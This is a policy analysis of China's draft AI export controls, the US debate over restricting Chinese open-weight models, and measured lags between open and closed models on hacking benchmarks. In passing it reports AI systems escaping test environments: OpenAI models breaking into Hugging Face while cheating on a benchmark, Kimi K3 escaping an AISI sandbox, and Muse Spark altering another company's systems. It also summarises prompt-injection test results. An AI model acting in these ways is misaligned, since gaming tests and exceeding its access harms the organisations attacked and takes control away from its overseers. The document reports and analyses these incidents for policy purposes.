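The proposed bans could affect open release more than the licences would. One would cover AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by Akin, another law firm. The automatic licences are only for restricted technologies, so if officials applied this ban to a general-purpose model that was very good at hacking, its developer could not lawfully publish the weights. It isn't clear that they would, since Akin describes the scope of the controls as unsettled.

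The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued a final catalogue by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, describes the changes as a proposal. Only a temporary duty to register is in force, which since 16 October has applied to exporters before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

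Registration has not stopped open releases. etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) cites a Chinese state media outlet's 22 October statement that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then published their technology. The draft may even hasten some releases, because the controls would not cover weights that are already public. A developer with a model above the thresholds therefore has a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect.

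### What Chinese developers changed

Some companies became more cautious in November. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro but still published its weights.

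Anyone with the weights can undo a model's training to refuse requests. If the developer has instead reduced an ability before publication by keeping material about attacks out of the training data, the user has to teach the model what it never learned. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can remove all the risk. They report no measurements of how much ability the models lost, so a skilled attacker may have lost little.

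The companies knew what officials were considering even before the October draft, which Ding and Anderson connect to the changes. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) says officials had been discussing limits on foreign access since June, in talks that involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

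Reputation may have played a part too. Kimi K3 had broken out of a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the security firm CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a point where they could do real harm, and that biological abilities would soon follow. His concern sounds like the one American developers express, but he could have reached it from test results and reports of attacks rather than because their restraint persuaded him.

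### Whether American restraint caused any of it

According to etnet, Chinese officials began preparing the revision in the first half of 2026. They could have started before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on 7 April or after the American order of 12 June, so the dates do not establish whether either step prompted the revision. A Chinese draft from before April would show that neither did, although both could still have affected later versions.

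Chinese officials seem to have borrowed a threshold from American rules, but not the policy behind it. The clearest sign of imitation is the number 10²⁶, which ChinaTalk notes appeared in a 2023 American executive order, the 2025 rule on model weights and a California law. The Chinese ministry said it had consulted common international practice. But this is the test that no Chinese model met, and ChinaTalk does not trace the other two tests to American rules. The 2025 American rule also exempted open weights, whereas the Chinese draft covers both open and closed models.

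China's own security fears better explain the parts of the draft about hacking. The ministry says terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI to attack essential systems. In August, before the draft appeared, Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open models, because Chinese surveillance already makes it hard to organise online without being caught. He thought fear of cyberattacks was more likely to do so, although China was already vulnerable to foreign states and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that AI could help make a dangerous pathogen might also alarm the leadership. Even then, he thought, officials might require developers to filter training data instead of banning open release. Tencent's and Moonshot's changes are consistent with this, though nobody has shown that officials ordered them.

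Security fears and American influence are hard to separate, because some of the evidence of danger comes from the United States. Chinese experts told Webster that American developers, who are about six months ahead, would probably run into new dangers first, so China could watch and respond. Over the summer, American companies reported that their models had escaped controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Beijing could learn from those accidents whether or not any American company had held back a model. Chinese officials who tighten their rules after an accident, while American companies are widening access, are responding to the danger. Influence by example becomes more plausible if they tighten after a new American limit that comes with no new evidence.

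Commercial advantage explains Alibaba's decision well, since its cloud business had apparently led it to keep the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed too. In *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published by Transpacifica in July, Webster listed signs of state pressure to watch for. One was a laboratory keeping a new model closed when it used to publish its best, and another was an open model with limits that the government had required. Alibaba's latest model fits the first description, but an ordinary change of business strategy would also explain it. The same decision by DeepSeek, which has no comparable cloud business, would be stronger evidence of state pressure. Profit is a poorer explanation for weakening a model's hacking ability, since security companies might have paid for that ability.

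The draft could also be retaliation. After American officials threatened sanctions over distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of acting against Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules had led some funds to make Chinese companies move abroad entirely. There is also a precedent from 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. But the ministry says the draft is not aimed at any country, and automatic licences would do little to punish Americans who use Chinese models. Refusing licences mainly for American recipients would be better evidence of retaliation. If retaliation was the motive, American policy would have influenced China, but through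 threats and denial rather than restraint.

China's treatment of AI as a strategic asset explains the widest range of the evidence. The draft also covers solar manufacturing and gene therapy, fields in which Chinese companies are strong. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, describes the technologies as national assets that give China bargaining chips to match America's. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules* (2026) finds a similar search for leverage in related October measures on tunnel-boring machines and dredgers. Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, had worried Beijing, which used its powers over investment to reverse it. The duty to register a change of owner also addresses that case.

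The asset and security explanations imply different treatment of older models. A model that could help someone attack a power grid becomes a less valuable asset when it falls out of the top ten, but it remains as dangerous as before. The ministry says it will remove outdated technologies from the catalogue. If it stops controlling models with dangerous abilities as soon as Chinese companies have better ones, it is probably protecting an industry. Security is the better explanation if the controls remain after those abilities become ordinary. The draft combines both approaches, since the ranking test moves with the frontier while the ban on malicious-code technology is closer to targeting a fixed capability.

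On present evidence, security fears and asset protection largely explain the draft, and American restraint adds little to that explanation. Anthropic's decision about Mythos may have made the danger more credible in Beijing, and American rules supplied one of the draft's thresholds. But nobody has produced a Chinese document or official statement saying that China held back because the Americans did.

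### Open models as Chinese diplomacy

China also has strong reasons not to follow an American example of restraint. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against reading this as unconditional support. Xi also called for AI to stay secure and controllable, and the phrase about openness dates back to a 2017 government plan, which predates current models.

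The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes it as a way to carry Chinese AI abroad. Even countries that are not China's allies already depend on Chinese models. The Japanese company Rakuten built a large, partly state-funded model on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's main national model uses Alibaba's Qwen. If China stopped publishing its models, it would lose some of this influence.

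The organisation could support selective restriction as well as openness. The Chinese ministry promises the organisation's members easier terms for technology exports that help them develop AI. That promise is worth more if non-members face ordinary licensing, so Beijing could reward friendly governments with access that others have to apply for.

American restrictions may increase what China gains from releasing open models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported two weeks after the June order that experts thought Washington's improvised decisions about access had weakened its effort to sell American AI abroad, and that it had paid too little attention to China's promotion of open models. A government that has just lost access to an American model has reason to want weights that nobody can withdraw, and each government that turns to Chinese models for this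 reason gives Beijing more reason to keep publishing them.

That incentive is strongest for models that are useful but not especially dangerous. China could keep publishing models that translate, write software and analyse documents while withholding the few that are best at hacking. American restraint might then help a Chinese developer win customers for its ordinary models and still encourage it to be careful with the dangerous ones.

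### What a joint limit would need

Negotiation could produce restraint that example alone does not. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reports that after Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the US and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI and cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. The Chinese ministry says it wants to work with other countries on the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. That would allow a discussion of open weights, but the agreement to start a dialogue does not limit any release.

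The dialogue also depends on a trade truce. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator now at a New York policy institute, told The National that the October draft showed how fragile the truce was and that American countermeasures were only a matter of time. If each government uses AI controls to pressure the other in the trade dispute, both will find it harder to believe that the other's proposed limits are about safety.

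A joint limit would have to define which models it covers. Size and training computation are easy to state, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Tests of a model's hacking or biological abilities would fit the purpose better. But each side would have to trust the other's results, and might not want to reveal the most sensitive tests.

Compliance would be easier to check than with a limit on training, because a developer cannot publish weights in secret. Leaks and releases under another name would be harder to deal with, since a government could deny approving them. The two sides would also have to decide whether a developer may publish a weakened version of a dangerous model, as Moonshot did, and who checks that it is weak enough.

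The exchange would be unequal because America's leading developers already keep their best weights closed, so an American promise not to publish them would be a small concession. China would be giving up a large part of its appeal abroad, so Washington would probably have to offer something else, perhaps access to chips. It could also offer to restrict American open models if they came close to the frontier. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes a coalition that Nvidia formed in March to build such models, with companies including France's Mistral AI. A joint limit would have to cover that coalition too, or its members could publish what Chinese developers had agreed to withhold.

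If China adopts the draft, it could easily carry out its side by replacing an automatic licence with an ordinary one, which officials could refuse. The United States has no equivalent control on open weights, so it would need a new legal power or voluntary commitments from its developers.

If China restricts new open releases, for whatever reason, limits in the United States and elsewhere will again have some effect. That effect will last until another developer, perhaps in France, Japan or the United States itself, publishes weights that match the closed models. People could still use and improve existing Chinese models.

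## Whether a country can keep foreign open-weight models out

When a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still try to stop people in its country from using them. Policymakers in Washington debated such restrictions in July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at a far lower price than comparable American models. Like import controls, these restrictions bind users and their suppliers rather than the foreign developer.

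### The debate after Kimi K3

American officials had already considered such measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They discussed adding several Chinese developers to the Entity List, issuing an official warning about them, and using supply-chain powers against their models. They also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four proposals. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and the remaining officials had a new reason to try because of K3.

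Part of the complaint was about theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but called covert, industrial-scale distillation unacceptable. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late for K3 to have been distilled from it.

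The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The reported options were sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

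### Whom each measure binds

| Measure | Who has to comply | Who can still use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on government use | Agencies and their contractors | Everyone else |
| Ban on named models | The users or hosts that the ban covers | People outside its reach; anyone can switch to an unlisted model |
| General ban on business use | Companies at home | Criminals and users abroad |
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud providers | Hosts within the country's jurisdiction | People who have a copy or use a foreign host |
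| Market access conditional on safety tests | Hosts and companies at home, and developers that want their business | If the model fails, people who have a copy or use a foreign host |

None of these measures stops a criminal who already has a copy of a model and the hardware to run it. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, he used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committee calls this an early warning for the United States. A ban on American companies using DeepSeek would not have applied to him. In July, Amodei opposed such a ban for the same reason.

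Restrictions on hosts could do more. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes a similar case for outlawing open models that fail a safety test. Attackers would need to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control and copyright law, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

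The comparison with copyright is closer, because people can copy weights as easily as films. A ban would probably deter casual users, who have little reason to look for an illegal copy. It would probably do less to deter someone planning to rob a bank, who has already decided to break a more serious law. He may still need someone to host the model, particularly one as large as K3, but MacCarthy admits that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres.

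A ban on hosting can also make law enforcement harder. Suppose 60 people would rent a model from American cloud companies to misuse it, and half of them give up when those companies drop it. The other 30 switch to foreign hosts or run their own copies, where American companies can no longer detect and report them. Allowing hosting but requiring hosts to identify their customers and watch for attacks might catch some of those 30, although it would deter fewer of the people a ban would have stopped.

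### Security, dependence and trade

A ban can serve other purposes much better. The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is mainly about data. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) says the department worried about federal employees typing sensitive information into DeepSeek's applications, because the company has servers in China, where the government has extensive legal access to them. A ban on government use addresses this directly, since the employees who might leak the data are the ones who have to comply.

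That reason does not apply to a copy of the weights on an American server, because the server does not have to send anything to China. The order still covers products other companies have built with DeepSeek's models. It warns that the models may contain malware or other flaws, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

Tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, provide better evidence about the models. AI agents can encounter malicious instructions hidden in the emails and web pages they read. In NIST's tests, agents running the most secure DeepSeek model it examined were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running American models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. A hospital would have good reason to avoid that model even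 if it ran the model on its own servers. But the results apply only to the versions NIST tested, not to Kimi or Qwen.

In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the House report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. The report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems, which he thinks is true of any AI system. He notes that DoorDash, the food-delivery company, already treats its models' output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. These precautions also protect against a faulty American model.

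The House committees also worry about dependence. They compare Chinese models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. An early ban on Chinese models might avoid a similar expense. The comparison is imperfect, since a company could keep running weights it had already downloaded if Beijing stopped new releases.

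A ban could also punish a Chinese developer for distillation by depriving it of American customers and hosting fees. Just Security objects that this would abuse national-security law. A company that thinks its intellectual property was stolen can complain to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market.

The Entity List seems badly suited to keeping foreign open-weight models out, since it restricts exports, not imports. Axios' sources expected a listing to cut off American access to a developer's models, but Z.ai was already listed when Hugging Face, an American company, used its GLM-5.2 in July 2026. A listing might still deter cautious companies.

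### Selective bans

The New York Times reported during the debate that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a ban on all Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Selective bans have advantages because officials can judge each model on the evidence, and companies can keep using the others. A ban can also cover only sensitive uses. For example, the government might keep an easily hijacked model out of power stations but let a shop use it to write product descriptions.

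K3 was a poor candidate for a selective ban on cybersecurity grounds because it trailed the best Western models by a wide margin. Z.ai's newest model became a better candidate in September, when, according to the House report, NIST identified it as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far. But attackers will try hardest to get models that are good at hacking. A selective ban is therefore more convincing as a way to protect American systems from a flawed model than from people who misuse a capable one.

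Lists of models also go out of date quickly, because developers release new versions every few months and anyone can modify and rename an old one. A Senate proposal tries to solve this by also covering "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one, including by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. That closes a loophole, but a company buying software may not know which model it uses. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which a customer could not have known from the name Composer alone.

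### The open letter and the lobbying

On 24 July, technology companies published a letter defending open weights. The copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI and Amazon.

The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. According to a summary of the letter by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), relying on a few closed systems also means that one failure could affect many users. This is a good argument against assuming that closed models are safe, but it doesn't address the objection that nobody can recall published weights.

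Nearly 200 start-ups separately appealed to the administration, arguing that small developers could not afford the leading closed models. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die". That may be an exaggeration, but Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a unit of text) as Chinese ones through an API. In August, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

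Companies on both sides had money at stake. A columnist for Fortune (2026) pointed out that Nvidia profits when more people run models on its chips, and The Decoder noted that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their own services. OpenAI and Anthropic were under pressure from cheaper Chinese competitors and were planning to go public.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. A later Times article, drawing on more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry, also said both companies were pushing for restrictions on national-security grounds. Anthropic declined to comment on the later article, but Amodei had already denied in a July statement that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight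 models. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and that China's progress was a reason to create a national framework.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can oppose a general ban on open weights and still want the government to punish Moonshot. Amodei openly supports action against distillation. In Microsoft's published text of the letter that OpenAI signed, the signatories also call unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern and ask for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

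Amodei's statement was misleading if Anthropic privately asked for a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because he opposed that kind of ban too. The Decoder's summaries do not specify which restrictions OpenAI or Anthropic wanted. One of Axios' unnamed sources said, without naming companies, that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Dean Ball, a senior OpenAI employee, had advocated official guidance that would make Chinese open models legally riskier to use, according to CEPA. The evidence that OpenAI wanted some restrictions is fairly good, but it does not establish that either company sought a general ban.

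### Testing models whatever their origin

Just Security and MacCarthy would restrict models based on safety tests instead of nationality. Every sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or escape human control before companies could use or host it in the United States. Regulators could withdraw approval if later tests revealed a flaw. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen body that might run such tests.

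China could hardly object in principle to an American review of foreign models. According to Just Security, any developer, foreign or domestic, must pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering a model to the Chinese public, although that review mostly concerns political and other content. American officials would not need Moonshot's cooperation to test its published weights, since CAISI has already tested K3.

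By then, though, anyone can have a copy. The regulator could test a model before publication only with the foreign developer's consent. Without it, the regulator can decide only whether law-abiding Americans may use a model that is already public. The threat of losing American business might persuade some developers to submit their models early or make them less dangerous, but it would matter less to a developer that earns little in the United States.

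Regulators would also have to decide which version of an open model to test. If they test it as published, it may pass because it refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker can then remove the refusals. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning or distilling them. But the developer of a closed model can detect some attempts and close the accounts. Testing the open model with its refusals removed would give a better measure of the danger, but many capable open models might fail, including American ones. The rule would then be close to the general ban its supporters want to avoid.

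Equal treatment would still be better than judging models by whether their weights are public. MacCarthy cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. The administration's voluntary testing scheme leaves out open models, so Meta could avoid a review of version 1.2 by publishing its weights, even though the model could not be recalled afterward.

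### What defenders would lose

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with an American closed model. Just Security reports that the model's safeguards treated the requests as attempted hacking and blocked them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and used it to analyse the attack and respond.

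A ban on business use would have made that response illegal for Hugging Face, the victim, which is subject to American law. It would have done nothing to stop the attack, which came from American closed models. Because Hugging Face ran the model locally, it also did not have to send evidence of the break-in to another company.

This was one incident, and an American open model might have worked as well. Programmes that give verified security professionals fewer restrictions might also have solved the problem, though a company under attack cannot wait days for approval. A ban could include a standing exemption for security work, which would cover cases like this one if companies could use it without asking first. The incident shows that open models can help defenders when closed ones fail them, but not that they help defenders more than attackers. Attackers used a DeepSeek model against South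 Korean banks a few months later.

### What was in force by December 2026

The Trump administration chose in August not to regulate open models through its new testing framework, which lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials left Chinese models to separate talks about procurement and access.

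The US government has banned DeepSeek from its own systems. The Department of Homeland Security published its order for civilian agencies on 20 October, but the order had been in effect since 24 July, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Many federal contractors must now find out whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek in government work, and report any use within three business days. Agencies can request exceptions, for example to protect an essential function, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence, which define the banned products more narrowly.

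The civilian order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. An agency could therefore comply by switching to Kimi or Qwen, and members of Congress want to close that gap. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar the government from using models from any "foreign entity of concern", or software that relies on them. The Senate proposal on derivative models would require the Pentagon to ban the models of ten named Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba. That proposal is part of the annual defence bill. In mid-October the bill was still in separate House and Senate committee versions, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 20 November the House committees were still asking for federal bans to go beyond DeepSeek.

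American businesses could therefore still use Chinese open models, except that federal contractors could not use DeepSeek's. Some had begun to reconsider using them anyway. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". It may have had another reason, since SpaceX, which had bought it in August, develops the competing Grok models.

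## How long the delay is and what causes it

A limit on American releases delays access to a capability only until a foreign open-weight model matches it, and several groups have measured how long that takes. Their estimates for models published in 2026 range from about two to eight months, depending largely on the tests they use. A restriction doesn't cause all of this lag, because foreign developers would need some time to catch up anyway.

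### How to calculate a lag

Researchers measure the delay by taking an open model's score on some test, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the time between the two releases. For example, in data that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The earliest closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, a delay of 153 days, or about five months.

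A small change in the score can change the estimated lag a lot, because closed models improve in steps. Epoch gives K2.6 a plausible range of roughly 148 to 159. If its true score were 149.9, the earliest match would be GPT-5, from August 2025, a lag of more than eight months, while at 155 it would be Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of two and a half months. Some of the uncertainty probably moves every model's score in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than these examples suggest.

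The choice of test matters as much. Suppose three closed models and one open model get these scores:

| Model | Released | Coding | Hacking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model A | January | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Closed model B | May | 70 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Closed model C | July | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Open model | September | 72 | 38 | 55 |

In coding, only model C scores at least 72, so the open model is two months behind. In hacking, model A did better than the open model in January, so the open model is eight months behind. By average score, it is four months behind. All three figures are correct, but the hacking figure matters most for someone who runs a hospital's computers.

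The measured delay also depends on when researchers measure it, because it is shortest when an open model is released and grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached the same level. K3.1 Pro was still the best open model on 3 December, so open models were by then 93 days behind.

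The starting date is harder to choose when companies hold models back. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same score earlier in private. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January but withholds it until May, and an open model matches it in July. The lag is six months counted from completion, but two months counted from release. A release limit can therefore shorten the lag measured from release even if no foreign developer works faster.

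### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers another Chinese model. The most detailed study of the lag in hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of its estimates of the delay by date. The latest, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, concerns Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mozilla made its own estimate, described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, using data from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time.

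| Date | Who measured | Open models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Leading models | General index | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General and hacking tests | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
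| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Leading models | METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Leading models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |
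| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Mondaq had called it equivalent overall to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, but CAISI matched those two models only on hacking ability.

Estimates disagree on whether open models are catching up. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's results show a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index shows a fairly steady one. Epoch's average delay grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026, but AISI's figure for hacking fell. Part of the disagreement may come from whether the gap is measured in months or points. If the leading models start to improve faster, a follower that stays four months behind will fall further behind in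 points.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely while some open developers still learn from closed models through distillation, so the rates probably won't last.

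### The British hacking tests

AISI chose 70 tasks from its suite of 96 so it could compare new models with older results. Eighteen need a technical background but little experience of security. Another 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten, and eight require more than ten. The tasks include finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and working out what a program does without its source code. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

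GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A real attacker has to string many such tasks together, so AISI also built simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model of its day.

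AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. When a model stalls, the cause is also hard to identify. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan, which better software around the model might fix.

The open models were cheaper to run at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A criminal could attempt about 70 attacks with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though that helps only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

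These open models matched closed models from November 2025 to February 2026. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Barry's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is at the long end of AISI's range. A longer delay would be expected if the jumps are harder to match, but Epoch's index uses different tests from AISI's.

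### Kimi K3's uneven abilities

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program. The table combines results from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

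| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to it. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access and told it to attack.

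K3 was closer to the frontier on general ability. Raschka puts it 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On ExploitBench, however, GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent in CAISI's July report, well above K3's 32. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between CAISI's report and the joint one.

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the difference. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on Claude's answers, K3 would have learned little about advanced hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. But GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern, although Anthropic has also accused its developer, Z.ai, of distillation. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and only four months behind in hacking. Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking.

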